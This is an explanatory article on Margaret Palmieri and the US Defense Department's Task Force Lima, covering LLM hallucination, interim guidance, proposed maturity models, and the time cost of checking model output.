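# Margaret Palmieri on generative AI and large language models in the US military, including Task Force Lima

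## Palmieri's office and the creation of Task Force Lima

Margaret "Margie" Palmieri was the first deputy head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the US Department of Defense (DoD) office for data, analytics and AI. She came from the Navy, where she had founded and directed the Digital Warfare Office and led pilot projects on the service's use of data, computing and networks. The DoD announced her appointment in March 2022. John Sherman, then the CDAO's acting head, expected her knowledge of the department to help the new office cut through the department's bureaucracy, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon names Navy’s Palmieri as deputy for new digital and AI office* (2022).

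She also served as acting head of the CDAO several times, as DefenseScoop reported in *Longtime CDAO deputy Margie Palmieri poised to depart defense AI hub*. She last did so in early 2025, between Radha Plumb's departure in January and Douglas Matty's arrival in April. Palmieri announced Matty's appointment to colleagues in an email, which DefenseScoop described in *Former Army AI leader tapped as Pentagon’s next CDAO* (2025). She left in August 2025, and Wade Yamada, from the Army staff, took over as acting deputy, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Deputy CDAO Margie Palmieri to Step Down*. When she warned in 2023 that language models make false statements, she was the second-ranking official in the office that was writing the DoD's AI strategy.

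Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered the office's creation in December 2021 and had its chief report directly to her. It merged the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the Office of the Chief Data Officer and an analytics program called Advana. In August 2025, the month Palmieri left, Hicks's successor Steve Feinberg placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion" in *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). On November 13, 2026, the DoD, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, as Newsroom America reported in *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent (2026) noted in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger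 after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name follows a presidential order on terminology and does not mark a technical milestone.

### Language models and the problem they posed

Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content on request. The kind that concerned the DoD most was the large language model (LLM), a program that continues text. Given the text so far as a series of fragments, w₁ to wₙ, each a word or part of a word, an LLM computes a probability P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ) for every fragment that could come next. It selects one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, building a whole answer one fragment at a time.

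The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and, at each point, compare its prediction with the fragment that came next. The penalty is −log P of that fragment, which is close to zero if the model gave it a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. Developers then make small adjustments to billions of numbers inside the model to reduce the penalty. Further training makes the model answer questions instead of continuing them.

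That penalty measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, not whether it is true. The likeliest text is also true where people wrote the same true thing many times, but it may be false on rare details. A model may have been trained on thousands of citations of military regulations, and so have learned their format, even if the one regulation a user asks about appeared in its training data once or never. The likeliest continuation is then a citation with the right form and an invented number. People in the field call this a hallucination, meaning a false or made-up statement that the model presents as true. It reads as fluently as a correct answer, so the prose gives the reader no warning. Developers can lower the error rate by connecting the model to a set of documents and having it show its sources, or by training it to decline when it is unsure, but neither method guarantees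 a true answer.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an LLM, in November 2022. Anyone with a browser could use it, including service members, without a program office buying, testing or approving it first. Staff could paste sensitive information into a company's system, and statements the chatbot had made up could end up in reports and influence commanders' decisions. Parts of the DoD had looked at generative AI before ChatGPT, but the department had no common position on it. By early summer 2023, officials saw that they had to decide whether to use the technology at all, what to use it for, which safeguards to apply, and how to buy and maintain it, according to Captain Xavier Lugo, the Navy officer who would lead the DoD's study of the subject. He was speaking at a think-tank event in March 2024, published as CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024).

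### The hierarchy of needs

The CDAO already had a general doctrine about AI when it took up LLMs, and that doctrine helps explain Palmieri's remarks. The doctrine, called the "AI Hierarchy of Needs", is a pyramid in the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023). Good data forms the base. Analytics come next, meaning the measures and visualizations leaders use to understand their own organization. AI, which the strategy calls "Responsible AI", is at the top and depends on testing and evaluation as well as on the layers below.

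Palmieri described the scheme in a 2023 interview with Bloomberg Government. She began with what she called foundational enablers, which the strategy places around the pyramid. These are skilled people and ways of buying that let the DoD reach commercial vendors with the newest products. She then turned to data, which she said must be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. She said much decision-making happens one step up, when someone turns that data into a dashboard. She stressed that users have to understand AI's strengths and weaknesses, and that AI differs from hardware because people must keep training and retraining it.

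Craig Martell, who headed the CDAO at the time, told reporters in November 2023 that the order is logical, not chronological, so nobody has to perfect the DoD's data before starting on AI. But he said that without high-quality data, both analytics and AI are "a fool's errand", MeriTalk reported in *Pentagon Unveils New AI Adoption Strategy*. The strategy applies the same thinking in an example where a user who asks for an advanced decision-support model might first get a simpler dashboard and use it to work out what to ask of the model.

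LLMs fit this pyramid awkwardly. A commercial model comes already trained on text the DoD did not collect and gives fluent answers on the first day, so its users seem able to skip the lower layers, but only for general questions. A chatbot that answers from personnel regulations will mislead people if its document collection includes a superseded version, however good the model is. The old argument about data therefore still applies to most of what the DoD would want from an LLM, but a model can also invent statements when its data is sound.

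### How the task force worked

Hicks set up Task Force Lima on August 10, 2023, in a Department of Defense memorandum to senior leaders, *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). "Lima" is the spoken code word for the letter L, as in LLM. The planners widened the task force's scope to all generative AI before Hicks signed the charter, but kept the name.

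She gave the group five aims:

- to speed up promising generative AI projects;
- to draw scattered development and research efforts into one community of practice;
- to evaluate solutions against the department's usual checklist for a new capability, which covers doctrine, organization, training, equipment, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy;
- to educate staff and build a culture of responsible use;
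- to coordinate the DoD's dealings on the subject with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and industry.

The CDAO chaired the task force through its Algorithmic Warfare Directorate. Lugo ran it day to day as mission commander, and the CDAO (2023) announced his role on the day of the memorandum. He was a supply officer with nearly 30 years of service, was trained in operations research, and had joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center about a month before it became part of the CDAO. The task force's findings and methods are thus the work of Lugo and his team. Palmieri spoke about the subject as deputy head of the office above them.

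In November 2023, Lugo's team had a core staff of roughly 15, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. Close to 500 contacts across the department also helped as a secondary duty, though Lugo admitted that some were only observing. Nearly 250 people attended a "Challenge Day" for industry and academia, and a public request for information drew more than 120 responses.

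Lugo had 18 months, a limit he credited to Hicks, although the two-page memorandum contains no deadline. He thought the limit wise because without one the group would "start studying this problem forever". The CDAO closed the task force slightly early, in December 2024. Lugo divided the work into three parts. "Learn" meant finding out what people in the DoD wanted from generative AI and what industry could supply. "Accelerate" meant supporting the more advanced projects with licenses, isolated test environments and trials in military experiments. "Guide" meant writing the frameworks for risk, security and testing that the department would keep afterwards, including a maturity model for matching models to tasks. In 2023 Lugo described these parts as phases, each feeding into the next, but by March 2024 he was calling them parallel lines of effort. The later description is closer to what happened,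 because the first guidance came out within a month of the start.

The task force could not issue policy. It drafted recommendations, and the CDAO's leadership or the CDAO Council, a body of officials from across the department, decided what to do with them. As a result, what Lugo's team concluded could differ considerably from what a soldier or sailor had permission to do.

### What people asked for

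The main product of the "learn" work was an inventory of use cases, meaning particular tasks in particular workflows for which someone proposed to use a model. Staff submitted them through an online portal, and Lugo said submissions came from a range of people, from junior enlisted personnel to Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. The inventory had about 180 use cases in November 2023 and close to 230 in March 2024. Most concerned LLMs, and proposals for images and other media were only starting to arrive by that spring.

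In November 2023, Hicks mentioned three kinds of use case to reporters: writing and debugging software, speeding up the analysis of battle damage, and summarizing both public and classified texts in a way that a reader can verify. Lugo gave more everyday examples. One project let staff ask questions about human resources policies and publications instead of searching through them, and chaplains wanted help with sermons. In February 2024, he estimated that in roughly 60% of the use cases people wanted only a chatbot to get them started on bigger pieces of work, as Nextgov reported in *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'*.

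Even dull tasks carried risk. Lugo gave the example of a tool that summarizes a person's email. It saves time, but the summary could leave out the one message about a meeting with the boss. Such an omission is harder to catch than an invented fact because the summary may contain no false sentence to check.

Hicks presented 180 as the number of instances in which the DoD had found that generative AI "could add value for us with oversight". Lugo, in the same DefenseScoop article, called the exercise an inventory of demand, and its entries ranged from projects under way to ideas that people wanted to learn more about. He also conceded in March 2024 that the list was limited by the imagination and knowledge of the people who submitted to it. The list is good evidence that many people in the DoD wanted a chatbot, but it only weakly supports the idea that a chatbot would do their tasks well. In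 the briefing where she gave the figure, Hicks said that most commercial LLM systems were not yet mature enough to comply with the DoD's ethical principles for AI. She thought models that some units had adapted with their own clean data might make fewer factual errors, partly because their builders could design them to cite sources.

### The interim guidance

Because staff were already using the tools, the task force issued interim guidance within 30 days of its founding, before finishing its final frameworks. Lugo summarized the guidance in two points at CSIS.

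The first was that existing rules still apply, including restrictions on what information may leave the DoD's networks. An employee who could not post a document on a public website could not enter it into a public chatbot either. The second was that a human is always accountable. Whoever signs a report is its author, even if software drafted it, and a commander who acts on a model's output is responsible for the decision. Lugo saw this as permission to experiment, but with a duty to be skeptical.

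The second point only partly addresses hallucination. It establishes who is responsible for a false statement and gives that person a reason to check, but it does not make checking easier, and an officer who has to verify every sentence of a summary against the originals may save no time. The guidance also did not circulate widely because of its classification level, even though it covered tools that anyone could use at home.

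The guidance allowed each service to set stricter rules. The Navy published interim guardrails in September 2023. Shortly afterwards, the Space Force temporarily stopped its personnel from using web-based generative AI tools such as ChatGPT for their work, citing data security. Lugo had known of the Space Force memo before it went out and told DefenseScoop that he would have had no reason to change it. However, he did not think a pause in one service should keep the task force from cautious experiments with public models.

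As a rule of thumb, Lugo sorted tools by where they ran. He called public services "the wild", the DoD's networks "the zoo", and the isolated systems inside those networks "the cages". A chaplain could safely use a tool from the wild to write a sermon, but for most military work Lugo wanted models that ran in the zoo or a cage, where the data could not get out. Users kept asking for the latest and best models, which were in the wild, so he challenged the companies to bring such a model inside the DoD's networks and keep it up to date.

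## What Palmieri said about hallucination and about useful applications

Palmieri made her fullest recorded remarks on language models on July 11, 2023, a month before Hicks created Task Force Lima. She was in a public conversation at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, with Jim Mitre, who directed its international security and defense program. According to OODA Loop (2023), RAND held the event to mark the CDAO's first year, so generative AI was one part of a discussion about the whole office.

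Palmieri said generative AI would be very good for some uses and not for others, but that people were paying too little attention to its possible downsides, "specifically, hallucination". She called hallucination "a huge problem for DOD" that mattered for how the department applied the technology. She wanted to work more closely with industry on such downsides and "not just hand-wave them away", as GovCIO's *DOD CDAO Rethinks Adopting Department-Wide AI Acquisition Guidance* reported.

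The appeal to industry makes sense, because the DoD could restrict its staff's use of a commercial model or make them check its answers, but mostly only the developer could change how often the model made things up. Palmieri did not say the models were unfit for military work, but neither GovCIO nor Breaking Defense, which also covered the event, reported her naming a task that a model did well. The concrete examples from 2023, such as debugging software and answering questions about personnel policy, came from Hicks and Lugo.

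### The GIDE trials

Breaking Defense's *Does Pentagon need an overarching AI acquisition plan?* reported that her office had just tried five generative AI models in the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). In GIDE, military staff use new data and AI tools on realistic versions of their own work. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, an Air Force officer, started the series at the commands that defend North America and later ran it for the CDAO. An ordinary military exercise takes place every 12 to 18 months, but the DoD held a GIDE about every 90 days. Strohmeyer said at CSIS in March 2024 that software engineers sat next to the staff, who told them immediately what did and didn't work.

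Palmieri described the generative AI trials as a way to answer basic questions about how the models worked, whether her office could train or tune them on DoD data, how users interacted with them, and what to measure. GovCIO's quotation on this last point is missing a word, but she evidently meant that there were no really great metrics for generative AI yet. Without an agreed measure, staff could see a model invent something but could not say how often it did so. Neither outlet gave scores or named the five models.

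GIDE IX, in March 2024, came closer to a controlled comparison. Logistics staff from several combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations, had a short time to recommend how to move supplies. Some had a generative AI tool that showed its sources, so they could check for hallucinations, and the others worked without it. This was a sensible design because it tested the plans people produced with the tool, which are what matter to the DoD, rather than the tool's raw output. Strohmeyer called it a "single blind" test but did not explain who was blind to what. The participants must have known whether they had the tool, so perhaps he meant that the people who judged the plans did not know who had used it.

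When the moderator asked for results, Strohmeyer gave impressions and no figures. He saw a lot of value in using the tools to search large amounts of public information, for example to find new changes in a road network, and to draft updates for commanders, which a person then edits. He did not say which group had made the better logistics plans, how long each had taken or how many false statements the users had caught. His account is evidence that experienced staff found the tools promising, but not that the tools improved their decisions.

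### Why training depends on knowing the failures

At RAND, Palmieri also gave a practical reason for studying hallucination before relying on the models. She said the DoD trains users on every operational system it fields and would do the same with AI. Before training anyone on a tool, an instructor must understand "what it's good at and what it's not good at" and which situations it suits. A unit that receives a chatbot before anyone has studied its errors would therefore lack proper instructions.

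This argument holds however often a model is wrong. Teaching people to use a tool is fairly easy if it fails often but always on the same kind of question. It is harder if the tool fails rarely but unpredictably, because the instructor can only tell users to check everything.

Language models make Palmieri's principle hard to apply. They choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Developers also replace the models every few months, so a list of known weaknesses can go out of date while a course is still teaching it. The principle still holds, but following it requires repeated testing and training rather than a single manual. Palmieri wanted the people who built and deployed the tools to think this through, and did not expect her own office to do all of the work.

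### Local experiment and central rules

Palmieri took a similar view of buying AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had just criticized the DoD for having no department-wide guidance on AI purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published on June 29, drew on the practices of 13 private companies, some of which stressed intellectual property and data rights when they negotiated contracts. It made four recommendations: that the CDAO make department-wide guidance a priority, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force each then write their own version.

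The auditors feared that, without guidance, the DoD could spend money on tools that did not fit its needs. Work on such guidance had stopped when the DoD created the CDAO, pending a clearer plan from the new office, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD lacks comprehensive guidance for acquiring AI technologies, says GAO* (2023).

The DoD agreed with all four recommendations. Twelve days after GAO published them, Palmieri said at RAND that the department was "not far along" with such guidance and that she didn't know "if we necessarily need to" provide it. She thought the DoD was too large and diverse to over-centralize, and wanted "innovation to happen at the edge", meaning in the units that do the work. She said her office had best practices to share but was not ready for blanket policy. The office also already ran Tradewind, a set of contracting services that includes a marketplace of AI products.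 DoD buyers can get these products faster because they have already been through a competition.

There is a good case for her position as applied to language models. In July 2023 nobody had reliable metrics for them, so a central rule would have had little evidence to support it, and a logistics unit knows better than a policy office which errors would ruin its work. But all language models hallucinate. If every unit experiments by itself, many of them will spend time discovering the same failures, which is close to the waste GAO had in mind.

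Palmieri had doubts about a common way of buying AI, but she did not rule out a common standard of performance. She wondered aloud how far testing should be a set of tools that the CDAO offers and how far a set of criteria that developers "must meet in order to field AI". GAO's request was also less centralized than a "blanket policy", since each service would have tailored the guidance. The DoD later told GAO that it would publish an instruction by September 2024. GAO still listed all four recommendations as open in April 2026, although its progress notes on them describe the situation in late 2023 and early 2024.

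### Useful applications and the Intel summit

At the Intel Public Sector Summit in November 2023, Palmieri said Task Force Lima had collected over 180 use cases in which generative AI could help, but most of her examples were of simpler technology. A DoD initiative had placed data specialists in each of the 11 combatant commands since 2021. They had digitized what she called "swivel chair" work, in which someone reads a figure from one system and types it into another. The DoD was also using AI to help maintain equipment and sort sensor data. Nextgov's *Pentagon initiative shows AI helps leaders decide in a ‘data-driven way’* reported that when people asked for AI, her office often found that "just basic analytics can bring a huge value".

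She did not apply this specifically to chatbots, but it suggests a test for them. A commander who wants to know how many trucks work needs only to query a maintenance database. The query returns the same number every time and cannot make one up, although the database may be out of date. A language model is worth the risk only where the material is text that a database query cannot handle, or where users cannot write the query themselves.

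Even a simple query requires someone to find the right database. Palmieri said that the DoD has more than 4,000 data systems, and that learning what is in them, getting access and combining them is "really boring and tedious, but essential work". The podcast ChinaTalk listed "data issues making her life difficult" among the topics of a later interview with her.

Palmieri also said at the summit that with AI "the users have to constantly be involved". She said the department's most successful AI projects were those in which users could mark answers as right or wrong and then go back and adjust the model. She wanted this feedback to be part of testing.

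### Other assessments from 2023

Two retired generals who had led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the CDAO's predecessors, had reached similar conclusions in April 2023. Jack Shanahan called hallucination "a showstopper for intelligence", and Michael Groen thought practical use was "still years away", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon should experiment with AIs like ChatGPT*.

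The outlet had asked chatbots for the two men's biographies. ChatGPT correctly identified Shanahan as a retired Air Force officer and former head of the center, but falsely added that he was a fighter pilot, an Air Force Academy graduate and an adviser to the AI company DeepMind. A newer version said he had two children, who did not exist. ChatGPT also got Groen's birthplace and college wrong. Some of the errors were plausible, since many Air Force generals are fighter pilots and Academy graduates. Both men's official biographies were online, but an analyst who asked for a profile of a little-known foreign officer would have had no such easy way to spot errors.

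Both men still wanted the DoD to experiment. Shanahan was more worried in the short term that the government was doing too little with the technology. He wanted to give it to users with limits, training and a way to report problems, and expected the first good uses in personnel, budgeting and logistics. Groen preferred to start with specialized AI for jobs such as managing inventories, and to add generative AI once it was ready. Palmieri's position in July combined much of both, as she wanted to experiment with users straight away, with data and simpler tools as the foundation.

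Hicks was somewhat more optimistic by November. Despite her doubts about commercial models, she said some staff already used DoD-adapted models in their regular work, under human supervision. She added that it would be "premature to call most of them operational", DefenseScoop reported.

### Can users catch the errors?

All four officials relied on people to notice when a model was wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, doubts that people can do this reliably. She says in *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, an article excerpted on the institute's website, "'Human-in-the-loop' is not always a meaningful mitigation". If a model bases a conclusion on thousands of data points, she says, nobody can go through them all to check it. She is especially concerned about using models to judge the sentiment in media reports, because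 people struggle to judge it themselves.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose a summary contains 100 factual statements, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. The chance of at least one false statement is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a reviewer catches 90% of errors, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If the reviewer catches only half, the chance is about 39%. The second case may be more realistic because checking is tiring. Washington Technology's *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024) reported that Martell told Congress that year that checking takes "a very high cognitive load".

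The best reply to Khlaaf is that users can help without catching every error in daily work. The users Palmieri praised at the Intel summit were correcting a model so that its builders could improve it. By checking a sample of answers thoroughly, users can learn how often the model fails and on what, and the DoD can then keep it away from tasks where those failures would do serious harm. The DoD can also favor tasks where checking is much quicker than doing the work. Finding a new road in a mass of public information takes a long time, but a person needs only a minute to check the one source the tool cites. Such review guards against false reports, but it does not reveal roads the tool missed.

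Military plans are a harder case. An official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* said that AI produced more courses of action faster, but that for the foreseeable future people would have to confirm that each was viable. An experienced planner can often do that but may miss a false figure on which the plan depends. Khlaaf's objection holds for broad judgments that rest on thousands of items, such as the mood of a population, and training users would do little to address it.

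### Hallucination in current models

Developers have reduced hallucination considerably since 2023. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist, asked models about his own life in a test much like the one on Shanahan and Groen. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude, including Opus 4.5 in February 2026, made no false statements. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from November 2025, got two facts wrong. One Chinese model avoided error but gave no useful biography, replying that it knew of no widely recognized person of that name.

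The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a much larger test, AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from six fields. Its main score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, with refusals counting as zero. A model therefore gains nothing by guessing if it is wrong as often as it is right. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, even the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8. By late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54, Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

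That is a large improvement in a year, but the models still make things up. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its overall score of 46 implies that it answered roughly 22% wrongly and declined only about 10%, so when it did not know the answer, it gave a false one about twice as often as it declined to answer. The questions are hard and test what a model remembers, so the figures do not give the error rate of a DoD tool that works from a set of documents. The best model also differed by field in the 2025 results, and Artificial Analysis advised users to choose a model for their use case rather than its general performance.

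## How the office proposed to decide when a model is good enough

Palmieri wondered at RAND whether developers should get testing tools or binding criteria, which she hated to call "a checklist", according to GovCIO. The criteria would apply to developers in government and industry. They could cover developmental testing, which engineers do while they build a system, and operational testing, in which its intended users try it under realistic conditions.

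Palmieri was talking about AI in general. Within months, her colleagues were working on a version for language models and calling its requirements "acceptability criteria". That term comes from Lugo and the office's slides and does not appear in Palmieri's recorded remarks.

Martell had a similar idea about older kinds of AI. Asked in 2023 whether computer vision could tell friend from foe well enough for armed drones, he said nobody could generalize. The DoD had to "determine the precision we are willing to accept for the use case", build to that standard and test, SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A* reported. He was more skeptical about LLMs, but suggested some uses that might be low-risk, stressing that he was not setting policy. One was writing first drafts of text or computer code, since a person edits the text and a programmer has to compile the code. Another was looking up facts that the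 user can then confirm. In each case, someone has a good chance of catching a mistake before it does harm.

### Matching models to tasks

Lugo explained the acceptability criteria to DefenseScoop in November 2023. If a use case needs summarization of a certain quality, he said, the DoD needs a model with that degree of maturity in summarization. He compared this to self-driving cars, whose maturity can differ with the road conditions. In this comparison, the acceptability criteria are the road conditions, and the maturity model rates what the car can handle. A model can therefore be good enough for one job but not another, just as a car might manage a dry highway but not a snowy street.

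In *Maturity Model Opening Remarks*, William Streilein (2024), the CDAO's chief technology officer, set out a three-step method: list the capabilities that a use case requires, rate how much success depends on each, and assess the model against those needs.

A chatbot that answers questions about personnel rules has to find the right passage and state it correctly, but its prose style hardly matters. If the task requires level 4 for finding passages and level 2 for style, a model rated 2 for finding passages and 5 for style falls short on the capability that matters, even though its average of 3.5 exceeds the required average of 3. Anyone who applies the method therefore has to compare capabilities one at a time, or at least give the important ones much more weight.

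At a conference in March 2024, Streilein said version 1.0 of the maturity model would have five levels, describing "how much the LLM autonomously takes care of accuracy and completeness", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Useful’ or ‘dangerous’* (2024). It would come with datasets for comparing models and a process for bringing a model of a given level into a workflow. His slides also linked maturity to automation. A unit needs more confidence in a model the more it lets the model do by itself, and it should decide the degree of automation in advance. Firing weapons would require much more confidence than planning.

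The next day, March 22, Martell used the driving scale to rate the whole field before a House Armed Services subcommittee. He said companies had claimed level five, but "objectively speaking, we're really at level three", with a few doing some level-four work. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he was about to leave the DoD and had grown frustrated with companies that pitched AI as "magic".

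Level three is a generous rating. On the driving scale, a level-two car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At level three, drivers may look away until the car signals them to take over. LLMs give no dependable signal when they start to invent things. Streilein had said the day before that an LLM's answers "always have to be verified", which sounds like level two. Martell probably meant the number loosely, to play down the companies' claims.

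Streilein wanted units to use the levels to learn what a model could do and what they had to add, such as a person to verify the output, not as a minimum standard for using the model, according to GovConWire's *CDAO’s William Streilein Talks Upcoming LLM Maturity Model* (2024). Gray (2024), writing for the engineering contractor Parsons, proposed a stricter scheme in *LLM Maturity Model for AI Risk Management in the DoD*, with three levels called Basic, Developing and Mature. Anything below Basic was "UNACCEPTABLE", and only Mature models, which perform near or above the best humans, could work unsupervised.

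Streilein's version was closer to the first of Palmieri's options, the set of tools. A good argument for it is that a mediocre model with a careful reviewer may produce better reports than a strong model with no reviewer. But it relies heavily on the reviewer, and a unit that badly wants a tool can easily persuade itself that its people will check everything. A minimum level is cruder, but it is harder for such a unit to get around.

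### The fate of version 1.0

The CDAO asked companies to help design the scale. Streilein, in *Accelerating AI Adoption for DoD Decision Advantage*, called for proposals in late 2023 and received more than 35. The office spent a full day on the subject at its symposium the following February. John Snow Labs had converted scores on existing tests into levels, and Tenet3 offered a scorecard for explaining a model's maturity. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were also on the program, so companies that sell access to LLMs were advising on a scale that could rate their own products.

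In his slides for the task force, Lieutenant Colonel Jeff Wong promised an "Initial Evaluation Framework" by the end of December 2023 (Wong, 2023). Streilein then promised version 1.0 of the maturity model by the end of June 2024. Inside Defense reported that Lugo had said an initial version would be out for comment "within the next month". In mid-July, Plumb, who had succeeded Martell, said that the task force's report on generative AI was nearly finished and due in August (DiNardo, 2024, *Task Force Lima report on generative AI nears 'final stages'*). In late October, DoD spokespeople had still not directly answered questions about the report and the task force's other products (DefenseScoop, 2024, *Questions on DOD's plans for generative AI swirl*).

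No public release of version 1.0 is known. CDAO's list of publications, *Resources*, has entries up to January 2025 but no LLM maturity model. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) does not mention one either, though it lists "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technology's problems. The office may have circulated a draft privately.

The closest public substitute, the GenAI Toolkit, came out on December 11, 2024. It takes project leaders through product development stage by stage, with questions to answer and 33 tools that the office added for generative AI, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). It includes a prescreening guide for deciding whether generative AI is the right technology at all. As the office described it, the toolkit guides a project but does not place models on a common scale, so a buyer would still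 need another way to find out which of two models summarizes well enough.

### Why maturity was hard to measure

The scale of levels relied on weak measurements. Many of the automatic metrics in Streilein's slides compare a model's answer with a reference answer written by a person. The simplest, exact match, counts how often the two are identical. Exact match works for a regulation number but not for a summary, because two good summaries of the same report may share few phrases.

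SelfCheckGPT does not need a reference answer. The tester asks the model the same question several times and measures how well the answers agree. The reasoning is that answers will be consistent if they reflect a fact the model has learned, but will vary if they are made up. The office tried two ways of scoring agreement. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in each answer to measure how close the answers are in meaning. Natural language inference (NLI) uses a second model to assess whether one statement supports or contradicts another. With either method, a score above 0.5 suggests that the model is more likely to be hallucinating.

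The office then had subject-matter experts rate the accuracy of the answers by hand. Their ratings had a "minimal relationship" with the BERTScore version and none with the NLI version, so on this material SelfCheckGPT was almost no help in identifying accurate answers. The slides call these results initial and note that the metric had shown promise in other work, so they do not rule it out for every use.

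SelfCheckGPT catches errors that vary from one answer to the next, but it can miss errors that the model has learned well. If a model has learned an outdated regulation number and gives it 95% of the time, the chance that five answers in a row all contain that number is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If all five agree, SelfCheckGPT would treat the false answer as reliable.

Having a different model check an answer is a partial remedy. According to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon domesticated the chatbot* (2024), Ask Sage, a system the Army used, had more than 150 models available and could have them check one another, on the theory that models from different makers are unlikely to make the same mistake. That should catch many random made-up answers, but it helps less if both models learned from the same outdated web page or are working from the same superseded document.

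Another approach is to have an LLM grade the answers. Four of the metrics in the office's experiment did this, but the slides still listed "Can we use the LLM as a judge?" as an open question. Checking whether this or any other automatic metric works for a given task means comparing its scores with experts' ratings, which takes a lot of the experts' time. According to the slides, small changes in a prompt can also cause large changes in the output, so a level that a model reached on one set of prompts may not hold for the way soldiers phrase their questions.

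To get better tests, the CDAO gave Scale AI a one-year contract in February 2024 to build a framework for measuring models, along with test sets for military tasks such as organizing the findings of after-action reports, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. But no test set can cover everything users might ask. Slides from a DoD information center, CSIAC (2025), explaining a later DoD guidebook on testing AI, describe comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible" for many AI components. They call for testers to describe a system's capabilities, limitations and risks beyond the conditions they tried. Palmieri had wanted instructors to have the same kind of knowledge.

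### When checking is worth the time

The February 2024 slides also contain a different approach, based on the user's time. Blair Johnson of the Georgia Tech Research Institute asked when a model saves time if a person checks every answer. Johnson assumed that the user asks the model, checks the answer and tries again until one is acceptable.

Let H be the time a person needs to do the task alone, M the time the model takes to answer, V the time the person takes to check the answer, and p the chance that the person accepts it. Each attempt takes M + V. If the attempts are independent, the person needs 1/p of them on average, so the expected time with the model is (M + V)/p. The speed-up is H divided by this, or pH/(M + V). Working with the model takes as long as working alone when p = (M + V)/H.

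Johnson gave times for three tasks:

| Task | Person alone | Model | Checking | Break-even acceptance rate | Speed-up if every answer is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a short script | 5 min | 3 s | 30 s | 11% | 9.1 times |
| Summarizing ten pages | 45 min | 20 s | 30 min | 67% | 1.5 times |
| Extracting names and other entities from a case note | 34 s | 3 s | 34 s | None | 0.9 times |

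(Captions in the slides mention break-even rates of 3% and 43%, but these times do not produce either figure.)

The script is a good use of a model even if the model is usually wrong, because checking a script is much faster than writing one. For the summary, the model has to be right about two times in three to break even on time, since the checker must read most of the original. Entity extraction saves no time even if every list is accepted, because checking the list takes as long as making it.

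The result for summaries is awkward for the office because Streilein had said that the most promising use cases were in the back office, where staff have many forms to fill out and documents to summarize. By Johnson's figures, a model that writes acceptable summaries 80% of the time would cut a 45-minute job to about 38 minutes. That saving is worth having across thousands of staff, but it is much smaller than a person would expect after watching a chatbot summarize ten pages in 20 seconds.

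Johnson conceded that the times came from very little data and that repeated attempts are not independent, since a model that has failed at a script once may well fail again on the same request. If the user instead gives up after one failure and does the job by hand, the expected time is M + V + (1 − p)H. With an 80% acceptance rate, the speed-up for scripts then falls from 7.3 times to 3.2. The break-even rate does not change, so the formula is still a fairly robust way to choose which tasks to try, although it is poor at estimating how much time they will save.

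### When the checker misses errors

Johnson's p is the chance that a person accepts an answer, not the chance that the answer is right. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right, and that a checker accepts all of those and 20% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 84, of which 4 (about 5%) are wrong.

Careless checking also makes the tool look better. Suppose a perfect checker takes the full 30 minutes over each summary in Johnson's example, while a hasty one takes 10 minutes and passes half of the wrong summaries. The speed-up is 1.2 times with the perfect checker and 3.9 times with the hasty one, but 11% of the summaries the hasty checker accepts are wrong. A unit that tracked only time saved would conclude that the hasty checker was using the tool far better. Acceptability criteria would need to limit the errors that remain after review, and a unit can measure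 those only by rechecking a sample of the accepted answers.

Using a model for entity extraction is attractive only if people stop checking each answer. The model needs 3 seconds and a person needs 34, so without checks the work would go about 11 times faster. But whether the result is acceptable would then depend on the model's own error rate. A reliable maturity rating would have been most valuable for this kind of task, because there is no time for human review to make up for a weak model.

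### Novices and experts

At the March 2024 hearing, Martell argued that generative AI would be most useful in helping "experts be better experts", and that the danger was in using it to replace experts or to let novices do experts' work. Representative Matt Gaetz, a Republican on the subcommittee, was skeptical. He said he found many novices "showing capability as experts" once they had access to a language model.

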